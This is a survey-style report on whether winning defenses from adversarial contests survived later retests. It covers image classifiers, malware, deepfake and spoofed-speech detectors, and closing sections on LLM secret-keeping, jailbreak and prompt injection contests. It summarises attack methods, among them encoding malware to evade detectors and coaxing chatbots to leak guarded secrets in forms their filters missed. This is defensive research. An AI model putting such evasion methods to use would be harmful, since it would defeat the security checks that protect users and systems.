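Queries let attackers tailor their attacks much more closely to the target model. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, who competed as JeromeR and won the non-targeted attack track, used their own network to compute a direction in which to change the image. They then moved the image in that direction, querying the target until its answer changed, and searched for the shortest distance that worked. They did this with two attack methods on each of 11 networks, kept the best result and refined it with further queries.

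After the contest, the organisers ran four gradient-based white-box attacks on the three winning defenses and two baseline models. The winners had been far more robust than the baselines against the contest's attacks, but this improvement carried over only "to a small extent" to the white-box attacks. This counts as a retest of the actual entries, and the outcome is best described as "weakened". This verdict is rough because the organisers compared the winners with the baselines and did not calculate what share of its score each winner lost.

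### TRADES and the other winning methods

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe the method that won, TRADES. They start from the two ways in which a classifier can fail under attack. It may get the unaltered image wrong, or it may get it right but place the image so close to a boundary between classes that a permitted change carries it across. The two kinds of error add up to the total error under attack:

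$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

Reducing a classifier's error on unaltered inputs can increase its error under attack. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into intervals as long as the largest change an attacker can make, and the correct label alternates from one interval to the next. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring interval, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker.

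TRADES lets the developer choose a balance between the two errors. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the training images:

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$, $y$ is the true label, and $L$ measures how far apart its two arguments are. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. For the second, an attack searches within the permitted distance $\epsilon$ for the altered image $x'$ whose output differs most from the original's, and training then reduces that difference. This pushes the boundaries between classes away from the images. The second term does not contain the label, so developers can also use it on unlabelled images. Ordinary adversarial training has only one term, the error on the altered image, so it has no separate weight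 for accuracy on unaltered images.

The setting $1/\lambda$ determines how much weight robustness gets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a fairly small network. Accuracy under a 20-step white-box attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

For the contest, the team trained three networks of different sizes with TRADES and added up their class scores, giving the largest network half the weight. Zhang and colleagues report that the entry beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance. The contest ranked defenses by median distance, so the margin in the official score may have been different.

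The runner-up, a team called Wilson, combined three networks it had trained on white-box attacks and on attacks transferred from other models. JeromeR came third with a training method based on an attack called Decoupled Direction and Norm. This method trains the network on the nearest image that it gets wrong, shortening the change to the original image if it exceeds a maximum length, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses the most damaging image within a fixed distance.

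### Retests with AutoAttack and MultiTargeted

The most widely used retest of these methods comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that many evaluations overrated defenses for mundane reasons, such as a badly chosen step size, and they wanted a test that nobody had to tune. The result, AutoAttack, runs four attacks:

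- The first is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the error is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far.
- The second works in the same way but uses a different measure of error and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the model err.
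- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack reports a model's all-or-nothing score against the four.

The new measure of error in the second attack fixes a problem with the usual one, cross-entropy. When a network is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of cross-entropy can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A developer could cause this just by multiplying all the network's class scores by a large constant, which changes none of its answers. Croce and Hein therefore divide by a difference between scores, so that any such constant cancels out:

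$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The $z$ values are the class scores, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and the third highest. If the three highest scores are 10, 6 and 2, and the first belongs to the true class, the result is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change the result. The second attack uses a version of this formula adapted to target classes.

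Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, had already attacked the TRADES model in another way. A standard attack that aims for any error usually moves the image toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and this can fail even when another wrong class is within reach. Suppose that an image can move left, where class C would outscore the true class, or right, where class B scores highest among the wrong classes but never outscores the true class within the permitted distance. An attack that starts on the right moves toward B and fails. In an example of this kind, two random starts succeed 75% of the time. Their MultiTargeted method succeeds every time in such an example because it attacks each wrong class separately, including C.

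| Model | Images | Accuracy without attack | Developers' figure under attack | AutoAttack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% | 53.07% |
| TRADES | Handwritten digits | 99.48% | 95.60% | about 92.8% | – |
| DDN training | CIFAR-10 | 89.05% | 67.6% | 66.44% | – |

The two CIFAR-10 models are not comparable because their perturbation limits differ. For TRADES, each pixel could change by about 8 steps out of 255, while for DDN training the limit was an L2 distance of 0.5.

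An existing kind of attack was enough to cause much of the 3.4-point drop for TRADES on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 53.70% using ordinary projected gradient descent with tuned settings and 180 restarts of 1,000 steps each. With the same amount of computation, MultiTargeted lowered it by another 0.6 points. Accuracy was 53.05% when an image counted as an error if any of their attacks succeeded. Two research groups with different tools reached almost the same figure, so a stronger attack of this kind would probably cause few further errors, though this is not a proof.

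The TRADES model also showed no sign of gradient masking. Square Attack alone left its accuracy at 59.43%, while the second attack, which uses gradients, reduced it to 53.10%, so the gradients helped the attacker.

AutoAttack is a standard test that Croce and Hein recommend only as a minimum. It is not an adaptive attack, since nobody designed it around TRADES or DDN training. This matters less here than it would for the 2017 winners, because neither method puts a denoiser, a random step or anything else in front of the classifier that an attacker would have to work around. So an attack that follows the network's gradient already targets the complete defense.

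Both methods held up in these tests, but the tested models are CIFAR-10 and digit classifiers that the researchers trained with the winning methods, not the contest entries. The developers' figure of 56.43% for TRADES was also a white-box result from the start. The retests therefore show that its developers had measured white-box robustness fairly accurately, but not that a good score against attackers with 1,000 queries predicts robustness to attackers who have the weights. The organisers did test this when they checked the entries, and the results were less favourable.

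### Training runs in which TRADES masks gradients

More recent work has found that models trained with TRADES are sometimes less robust than they look. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network several times on CIFAR-100, changing only the random starting point. In one normal run, accuracy was 24.4% under a quick 10-step white-box attack and 20.3% under AutoAttack, which is more thorough. In another run, accuracy was higher under the 10-step attack, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, about half that of the first run.

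Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, accounted for most of the difference. It reduced the second model's accuracy to 12.2%, far lower than the 10-step gradient-based attack did. Li and colleagues also found that the model's error surface was jagged and concluded that the training had masked its gradients.

This happens because, as with single-step adversarial training, a network can make the second term of the TRADES formula small without becoming robust, by becoming hard to attack with the particular method used in training. During some stages of an unstable run, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones.

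Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under the 10-step attack was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. How often this happened depended on the weight given to robustness and on the images:

| Robustness weight ($1/\lambda$) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 runs | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

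Smaller training batches and larger learning rates also made the problem more common. Li and colleagues largely prevented it by briefly adding random noise to the training images when they detected that the attack was converging poorly. This reduced the average gap between the quick test and AutoAttack from 14.7 points to 4.5.

The CIFAR-10 model that Zhang and colleagues published used a weight of 6, and its small loss under AutoAttack suggests that it came from a normal run. The contest entry is harder to judge because it classified Tiny ImageNet images, on which all three runs with a weight of 3 went wrong, and the team's description does not give the entry's weight. Even so, TRADES probably did not win the contest because of masked gradients. The attackers never saw the target's gradients, and masking would have made the entry look stronger, not weaker, in the organisers' white-box check.

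### Current rankings

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 models on it that were tested under the same kind of per-pixel limit as TRADES. Their mean accuracy under attack was 53.44% and the best model reached 75.28%, so the TRADES figure of 53.08% is now slightly below average. DDN training is further behind, at 66.44% compared with a mean of 76.36% for the 20 models in the corresponding L2 ranking.

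These methods have fallen in the rankings because newer models are better, but their own scores have stayed close to what their developers reported. Developers still build new training methods on TRADES, which is why Li and colleagues thought its unstable runs were worth investigating.

The best model on the main CIFAR-10 ranking classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.92% for TRADES. Some of the accuracy loss from making TRADES robust was therefore avoidable. But an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 steps still causes the best model to misclassify about a quarter of the images.

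### The all-or-nothing contest

CAAD 2018 kept most of the rules of the 2017 contest. According to Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), the two main differences were that attackers could change each pixel by up to 32 steps, twice the previous maximum, and had to process 1,000 images in 1,000 seconds, nearly five times as fast as before. Attackers could also study the winning programs from 2017, which the teams had made public.

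Forty-eight attackers took part. The winning defense, by a team that included researchers from Facebook, classified 50.6% of the images correctly under every attack, and the runner-up 40.8%. According to Xie and colleagues, every other defense scored below 10%, many of them below 1%.

Sharma and colleagues won both attack tracks, and their non-targeted attack helps explain these low scores. They used a neural network already trained to turn any image into an adversarial example, so the attack needed almost no computation during the contest. The network had learned to make changes of up to 16 steps, and the team doubled them. In their own tests, the attack fooled the top two defenses of 2017 on at least 99.9% of the images. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one such attack is enough to reduce a defense's score to almost zero.

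The same team came third in the defense track with an entry that kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, leaving four brightness levels, each 64 steps wide. A change of 32 steps can move any value from 32 to 223 into a neighbouring level, although the team had reasoned that such a coarse scale would remove any change of that size.

Sharma and colleagues' defense originally classified 2.0% of test images correctly under their own attack. Adding random noise raised this to 23.8%. They then noticed that the attack made most classifiers predict "jigsaw puzzle", so they changed the defense to output its second choice whenever "jigsaw puzzle" came first, which raised accuracy to 42.0%. They acknowledged that this last improvement was possible only because they knew the attack perfectly. In the contest, where the entry also faced 47 other attackers, it scored below 10%.

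### Whether denoising or adversarial training won CAAD

The winning entry combined adversarial training with a technique called feature denoising. Xie and colleagues had noticed that a small change in the pixels produces a lot of noise in a network's internal features, the grids of numbers that its layers pass on. They therefore inserted blocks that clean these features inside the network, whereas the 2017 winner had cleaned the image before classification. The best version replaces the feature $x_i$ at each position with a weighted average of the features at all positions:

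$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{\sum_j w(x_i, x_j)\, x_j}{\sum_j w(x_i, x_j)}$$

The weight $w$ is larger for features that resemble $x_i$. A learned layer then processes the average, and the block adds the result to the original features. This lets the network learn how much cleaning to apply, which matters because averaging also removes useful detail. Without the learned layer, accuracy under a 100-step white-box attack fell from 45.5% to 36.8%.

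The adversarial training was unusually thorough. For every batch of images, the team computed a new 30-step attack on the current network and trained only on the attacked images. Training a large network without denoising blocks took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors. Sharma and colleagues had dismissed adversarial training on images of this kind as "computationally impractical", so the winner's advantage came partly from its computing resources.

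Xie and colleagues measured what each part contributed by testing several models against the five best attacks of 2017, with all-or-nothing scoring and a limit of 32 steps:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2017 winner | 0.04% |
| Adversarial training, no added blocks | 43.1% |
| With four added blocks that do no denoising | 44.1% |
| With four denoising blocks | 46.4% |
| With denoising blocks throughout the network | 49.5% |

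Adversarial training alone provided most of the robustness. Four denoising blocks added 3.3 points, about one of which came from making the network larger.

The denoising model also had a small advantage in the team's white-box tests. After 2,000 attack steps, it classified 42.6% of images correctly, compared with 39.2% for the same network without denoising. In these tests, the attack had to make the model predict one wrong class, chosen at random from about a thousand. This is harder than causing just any error, because the chosen class may be unrelated to the picture. An attacker who only wants the model to be wrong can choose a similar class, such as another breed when the picture shows a dog.

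Gowal and colleagues retested both networks with attacks that counted any misclassification as a success, with a limit of 16 steps. The denoising model still did better against ordinary projected gradient descent, but the two models were "on par" against MultiTargeted, the stronger attack on both. They suggest that an attacker can push the denoising model into fewer wrong classes, and standard attacks often miss an adversarial example when few classes are within reach. They add that their result does not necessarily contradict the original one, since the two tests gave the attacker different goals.

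If this is right, the denoising blocks made it harder to push the model towards a particular wrong answer but did little to stop an attacker who would accept any wrong answer. Nearly all the robustness to the second kind of attacker would then come from adversarial training, which both models had. The contest entry might have won without denoising. Removing the blocks from the team's test model lowered the model's score by 6.4 points, and a similar drop would have left the entry at about 44%, still ahead of the runner-up.

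The retested model had four denoising blocks, whereas the contest entry used a different network with denoising blocks throughout. The entry's developers measured 40.4% accuracy under a 100-step white-box attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16 intensity levels. The attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, so this result probably overstates how well the entry would do against an attacker who only wants an error. In the retest, the denoising model's one remaining advantage was higher accuracy on unaltered images, 66.8% compared with 64.1% for the network without denoising.

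## What happened to winning detectors of malware, deepfakes and spoofed speech?

Real attackers already try to evade detectors of malware, fake video and fake voices, and no contest rules limit how much they can change a file. In an accuracy contest, the organisers score every detector on the same hidden files, which nobody adapts to a particular entry. In an adversarial contest, people or programs keep changing the files until a detector fails to flag them. An accuracy contest does not test whether a detector can withstand this, so a later attack that defeats the winner does not contradict the contest result.

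| Contest | What the detectors faced | Winner | Retest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware, 2020 | Rival teams with queries | PEberus | Not retested |
| Windows malware, 2021 | Rival teams with queries | Ceschin and Botacin | Not retested |
| Android malware, 2025 | The organisers' attack program | DeepTrust | Not retested |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge | Fixed hidden videos | Selim Seferbekov | Collapsed |
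| ASVspoof 2019 (speech) | Fixed recordings | Several systems | Entries not retested, rebuilt models vulnerable |

Researchers have attacked detectors that won accuracy contests, but no independent retest of detectors that won adversarial contests has been found. For the adversarial winners, the best evidence is how well attackers did against them during the contest.

### The 2020 Windows malware contest

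An attacker cannot change a program as freely as a photograph, because the program has to keep working, but can add a lot to it. The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition tested detectors against such changes. Its 2020 edition, run by Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI, was the first to let teams submit defenses.

CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that the contest drew about 60 registrations but only two valid defenses, and that the organisers added a baseline defense. A valid detector had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, flag at most 1% of harmless programs and return a result within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malware samples and could submit altered versions to each detector, which returned only "malicious" or "benign". The organisers ran the altered programs in an isolated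 environment to check that they still behaved like the originals.

The winner was PEberus, from the Technische Universität Braunschweig. Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, describe three layers of defense:

- Three checks look for padding, meaning harmless-looking content that an attacker adds where it will never run. They flag data in the gaps between a file's sections, an unusually large block at the end of the file, and duplicate sections.
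- Six classifiers examine the file. Four use versions of Ember, a public set of features from more than a million Windows programs. A fifth counts byte patterns, and a higher count can only raise its malware score, so adding harmless content can't lower it. The sixth looks for signatures of known malware.
- A memory of flagged files catches attackers who make a small change and try again. The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge had banned this kind of memory.

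PEberus flagged a file as malicious if any of PEberus's components did, so an attacker had to get past all of them at once. In the contest, 23% of the attackers' working samples got past PEberus, compared with 58% for the runner-up and 94% for the baseline.

The 23% is an average over five attackers of very different skill. One tried to hide malware by adding content from harmless files, and never got past PEberus. Another signed the malware files with homemade certificates and got 18% of the files through. But a team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil got all 50 samples past PEberus and the other two detectors. All three defenses therefore scored zero against the strongest attacker and differed only in their average scores.

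The Brazilian team had also built the second-placed defense. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team first appended random bytes and text from harmless programs, which got 36 samples past the baseline and 8 past their own detector. These accounted for all 44 of the team's points at that stage, so PEberus had stopped every sample.

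They then hid each piece of malware inside another program that unpacks the malware when run, which defeated the baseline. Adding unused references to system functions defeated their own detector. PEberus could still find telltale text in the hidden malware, so they encoded the malware with simple methods that programmers have used for decades, and it evaded PEberus.

This attack was adaptive in the practical sense, since the team changed its method according to which detectors still caught it. The attack needed only 741 queries. PEberus examines a file without running it, so it could not tell what the encoded part would do. Quiring and colleagues suggest also analyzing the file as it runs, a step they had left out because of the five-second limit.

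The organisers later found that their system had accepted even samples that crashed during the last five days of the contest. This error can't explain the team's perfect score, because the team had uploaded its final samples more than a week earlier.

The method also worked against antivirus products outside the contest. In a small test, CUJO AI submitted ten of the original malware files to VirusTotal, a website that runs many antivirus products, and on average 79% of the products detected them. The Brazilian team's winning attack lowered that figure to 62%. Packing the originals into a self-extracting archive with WinRAR, a common compression program, lowered it more, to 53%.

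PEberus counts as not retested, although its code is public. Its contest result shows only that it stopped attackers who padded malware with harmless content and failed against a team that encoded the malware.

### The 2021 Windows malware contest

Six detectors qualified in 2021. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), attackers made almost 90,000 submissions, and fewer than 0.2% got past the best detectors. This figure isn't comparable with the 23% from 2020 because it counts every submission. The 2020 figure counts only samples that the organisers had checked for working behaviour, and they apparently checked a sample only after it had fooled at least one detector.

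0.2% of 90,000 submissions is 180. The top attackers got between 25 and 32 malware samples past every detector, so a skilled attacker could succeed repeatedly while barely changing the percentage. Still, nobody matched the Brazilian team's perfect score against the malware detectors in 2020, so the defenses as a group had probably improved.

Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, of the Brazilian team, won both the defense and the attack track. Alejandro Mosquera came second in both, with a defense that *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* calls "defense-in-depth". CUJO AI attributes part of their success as attackers to knowing how their own detectors worked. For those detectors, the contest was closer to a white-box test than its rules suggest. Neither entry has a known independent retest.

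### The 2025 Android malware contest

In the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, organised by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, teams ran the organisers' attack code on their own detectors and submitted the results. The code adapted to each detector automatically by searching for changes that fooled it, but nobody studied how a detector worked and designed an attack specifically for it.

In the main track, detectors received each app as a list of about 1.46 million yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for a certain permission. The attacker knew the features, could query the detector without limit, saw its confidence score and could change up to 100 features. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winning detector, which combines two neural networks. Both had adversarial training, one in a stronger form.

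DeepTrust uses the strong network's score if that score is at least 0.78. Otherwise, it uses the weak network's score if that network classifies the app as malicious or a separate check flags the app as unusual. If neither happens, it uses the strong network's score. The table shows the share of malware that each detector caught.

| Detector | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
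| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Strong network alone | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Weak network alone | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| SecSVM, the runner-up | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |

DeepTrust won by a wide margin, yet it missed four out of five malicious apps under the strongest attack. The strong network could not have entered by itself because it flagged 1.7% of harmless apps, above the 1% limit.

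Combining the networks clearly helped at 100 changes, possibly because it is harder to fool two different networks with the same changes, which would be real robustness. But the attack may instead have become less effective because the reported score switches from one network to the other. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues count this switching as an advantage, since the attacker cannot tell which network produced the score. However, an attacker who knew the design could build copies of both networks and lower both scores together. Without a test of that attack, it is unclear how much of the 19.9% would remain.

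In a second track, the attacker modified real apps instead of lists of features, which matters because a modified list may not correspond to any working app. DeepTrust was not an official entry, but its developers report that it caught 77.7% of the modified malware, almost as much as it caught without an attack. The best official entry caught 35.8%. The attacker knew neither the detector nor its features, so this track tested DeepTrust less severely than the main track did.

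The closest thing to a retest covers the runner-up's method, SecSVM. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program by trial and error to evade malware detectors. At each step, the program either adds a piece of code from a harmless app to the malware or submits the malware to the detector, which returns only a yes or no. It trains on a substitute detector before attacking the real one. Its average success rate was 78.8% across seven kinds of detector, including SecSVM. DeepTrust was not among them and has still not been retested.

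The same experiments give a reason to retest detectors that rely on adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues reduced white-box attack success below 17% by training a detector against their own attack. After training against an older attack, the detector was more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. Protection also weakened when attackers had code fragments that the defender had not used in training.

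Developers also have to retrain malware detectors as apps change over the years, a problem that image classifiers mostly avoid. McFadden and colleagues found that ordinary retraining restored a hardened detector's accuracy but reduced its robustness, although they also developed a form of retraining that preserved both. A contest result may therefore no longer hold after the detector's next update, even if attackers have found nothing new.

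### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge was an accuracy contest in which no attacker could respond to the entries. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers filmed paid actors, swapped their faces with eight methods and kept 14,000 videos hidden for scoring. The hidden videos included real deepfakes from outside the project.

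Detecting deepfakes was hard even without attackers. The survey *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021) reports that 2,114 teams took part, and that only about 60% of submissions scored at least as well as a detector that answers "50% likely to be fake" for every video. The top five entries reached at most 70% accuracy, according to *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021). An entry by the company NTechLab did better than Seferbekov's winning detector on a subset covering almost half of the final test videos, so the winner's lead depended on which videos were counted.

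*Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) tested the winner on another collection of deepfakes, again without an adversarial attack. The detector's precision was 71%, meaning that 29% of the videos it flagged were real. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of fakes caught, was 81%, so it must have caught about 94% of the fakes. The detector was still useful on new material, but it raised many false alarms.

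The winning deepfake detectors did much worse against people trying to fool them. In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2020), Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues attacked networks from the challenge's top three entries. Three of the four researchers had helped organise the challenge, but none had built the winning detectors. They used 100 real and 100 fake videos and tried to make the detectors label the real ones fake and the fake ones real. White-box attacks succeeded on every video the detectors had classified correctly. The largest change to any pixel averaged only about 2 steps out of 255.

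Attackers without the winner's weights had to use transfer attacks. Each detector first finds, crops and resizes the face in its own way, which can spoil a carefully computed change to the image. Neekhara and colleagues therefore computed changes that still worked after they shifted and blurred the image and added noise to it. This technique, called expectation over transformation, had already broken random resizing in image classifiers. They also computed a single pattern that an attacker could add to every frame of any video. The pattern could change pixels by up to 40 steps, which made it easier to see, but someone without technical knowledge could use it.

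The table shows how often each attack fooled the network from Seferbekov's winning entry.

| Network used to compute the attack | Basic attack | Attack built to transfer | One pattern for all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seferbekov's own | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NTechLab, EfficientNet B7 | 94.0% | 99.0% | 94.5% |
| Team WM, XceptionNet | 13.0% | 49.0% | 77.5% |
| Team WM, EfficientNet B3 | 21.0% | 46.5% | 66.5% |

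NTechLab's network had the same architecture as Seferbekov's, which probably explains why attacks on it transferred so well. The winners had also published their architectures and training methods, so an attacker could have trained a similar network. But even an attacker who used a different architecture could fool the winner about half the time with changes that were hard to see.

The winning deepfake detector failed under white-box attack. However, Neekhara and colleagues list a single network for the winning entry, whereas *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* describes it as an average of seven. The seven differed only in their random starting points, so an attack on one would probably transfer well to the others.

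### Deepfake contests with competing forgers

Later contests brought in people who make deepfakes. *DFGC 2022* (2022) describes a contest with separate tracks for making and detecting deepfakes. Eight teams' detectors reached the final test. Most of them missed fakes more often than they wrongly flagged real material, and unfamiliar kinds of fake were especially hard to detect. The winning detector, by a team called HanChen, counts as not retested.

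ImageCLEF 2026 scored teams that made deepfakes on how well their images evaded the organisers' detectors and those of other teams. Kim, Kim and Woo (*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, 2026) generated 1,002 faces and altered them to fool twelve detectors whose weights they had, changing each pixel by at most 2 steps. In their own tests, the images also fooled five further groups of detectors 89 to 100% of the time. In the contest, the images evaded the organisers' detectors 90% of the time but other teams' detectors only 57.6% of the time.

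Attackers who test their own work can evidently also overrate it. Kim and colleagues had found that cropping the image to the face often spoiled their changes, and they could not fix this within their 2-step limit. Neekhara and colleagues had allowed larger changes and prepared for different crops. The 57.6% therefore does not show how the other teams' detectors would do against an attacker who had studied them. The contest is too recent for there to be a known retest of its winner.

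### Spoofed speech

Some banks and other services recognise customers by their voices. An impostor may play back a recording of the customer or imitate the voice with software, so developers add a detector, called a countermeasure, in front of the voice recognition system. The ASVspoof challenges have compared countermeasures since 2015. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) describes the 2019 edition, which had one task for synthetic and converted voices and another for replayed recordings.

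Every spoofed recording in ASVspoof 2019 was an attack on voice recognition by a simulated attacker, but the organisers did not adapt the attacks to the countermeasures under test. The competition was therefore an accuracy contest in the sense used here.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification*, rebuilt several high-performing countermeasures from the 2019 challenge and attacked them with single-step attacks and projected gradient descent. All were vulnerable to white-box attacks, and black-box attacks computed on other models also worked. These results are evidence against the methods, but the official entries count as not retested because the study attacked rebuilt versions. A real impostor would also have to fool the speaker verification system with the same recording.

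The same four researchers then tried to fix the weakness. In *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) report that both smoothing the input and adversarial training helped. The gain from smoothing deserves more suspicion, because smoothing resembles the image-cleaning steps of 2017, which protected classifiers until attackers accounted for them when computing their attacks.

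## Did defenses entered in prompt injection competitions hold up?

No known independent study has retested a defense that won a prompt injection contest. During the main contest, attackers broke every entry. More evidence exists on defenses published outside contests. When other researchers ran adaptive attacks on twelve of these, most of the defenses failed almost completely. One of the twelve, Spotlighting, had also appeared in a contest.

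### The 2024 secret-keeping contest

Debenedetti and colleagues ran a capture-the-flag contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, in which the chatbot guarding the secret was either GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B. A team's added instructions and its two filters could each be at most 512 characters. One filter was a Python program that could read the secret and edit or block the answer. The other was a set of instructions to a language model, which could rewrite the answer.

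The contest ranked defenses by how few teams broke them. According to the organisers' announcement, *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, 2024), the team Hestia took the first two places with defenses that other teams broke three times in total. Another team, WreckTheLine, broke every defense except its own and was the only team to break the winning one. RSLLM placed second among the teams with a defense that five teams broke, and WreckTheLine placed third with one that six teams broke.

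All three teams planted decoys and used the Python filter to remove the real secret and simple variants of it. Hestia and RSLLM also changed the capitalisation of the chatbot's answers, so an attacker who got the right characters still had to work out which were capitals, with only ten guesses. Hestia used its second filter, a language model, only to restore normal capitals, because the model often made unwanted edits when given more complicated instructions. WreckTheLine had no second filter. Its prompt described revealing the secret as harmful and illegal, to draw on the chatbot's safety training.

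The best attackers got the chatbot to convey the secret in forms the filters did not recognise. Sometimes a filter helped them by changing answers that contained the real secret, so they could check a guess without using a scored attempt. Debenedetti and colleagues found it worrying that filters failed even though the defenders knew exactly which short string to protect. They expect filtering to be harder when the forbidden content is an idea, such as misinformation.

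Attacking teams extracted the secret at least once in 610 of 1,186 pairings of a team with a defense, or 51%. They succeeded in only 5,461 of 137,063 individual chats, or 4%, a rate that makes the defenses look much stronger than they were. Both figures include practice chats. Successful chats were more likely than others to have four or more messages from the attacker (15% compared with 6%).

Six of the seven best defenses, including the winner, ran on Llama-2. Hestia's members thought that GPT-3.5 followed a defender's instructions better, but that once an attacker got it to cooperate, it also followed complicated instructions for disguising the secret. They thought attackers could get Llama-2 to cooperate more easily, but that it usually disguised the secret only slightly, so a filter could catch it. If they are right, the winning defense relied partly on Llama-2's limited abilities, and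 the same prompt and filters might do worse on a more capable model.

This report counts the winning defenses as not retested, although the organisers released the code of all 44 entries along with the chats. The winner would probably fail against an attacker who could read its code, because the attacker could immediately recognise its decoys and see which variants of the secret its filter missed.

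### Other contests in which teams entered defenses

In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, defenders could retrain the model as well as add filters. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes tournaments between five university teams that built coding assistants and five that built automated attackers. The attackers posed as users and tried to obtain insecure code or help with cyberattacks, which is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection. All the assistants used an 8-billion-parameter model that Amazon made for the contest. Each attacker had 200 conversations of up to five prompts with each assistant. The organisers lowered a defender's score if its assistant had become less useful.

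Attackers had no access to the model's weights. They did not know whose assistant they were facing, because the organisers reshuffled the identities for every tournament. From the second tournament on, they had 200 practice conversations per opponent but could not change their programs by hand before the scored round. The organisers wanted attacks that worked on many assistants, so the results are weak evidence of how any one assistant would fare against people who had studied it.

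Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* names PurpCorn-PLAN, from the University of Illinois, as the winning defender. The defenders seem to have improved during the contest. *RedTWIZ* (2025), by the second-placed attacking team, reports that the team's success rate fell from 27.8% in the first tournament to 12.3% in the third, even though it had added new attack strategies and a planning component.

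One defending team later reported in *PurpCode* (2025) that its 32-billion-parameter model produced secure code in response to 77.6% of the contest's attack prompts, compared with 57.3% for the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4. The team ran this test itself, using old prompts and a model four times the size of the contest's. Outsiders would struggle to run a proper retest because Amazon shared the contest model only under strict controls.

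Under Amazon's rules, the 2026 Nova AI Challenge again matched developers of coding assistants against attacking teams, this time on whole web applications. According to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, the final was scheduled for September and the winners were to be announced in October. There is no known retest of its entries or of the 20 defenders from the tournament that Jain and colleagues held in spring 2026.

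Even less evidence is available from Singapore. AI Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs* describes an eight-month jailbreak contest with an attack track, then a defense track. More than 100 teams took part, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models (LLMs) Track 1* (2024) lists three winning attackers. Jia, Yan and colleagues (2024) report on the attack track in *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1*, but no published results for the defense track have turned up.

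### Five defenses for an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a contest in which the organisers supplied the defenses and the 839 participants only attacked. The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025 and simulated an assistant that reads a user's email. Participants wrote emails for the user's inbox, and an attack succeeded if it made the assistant send a particular message to the attacker's address.

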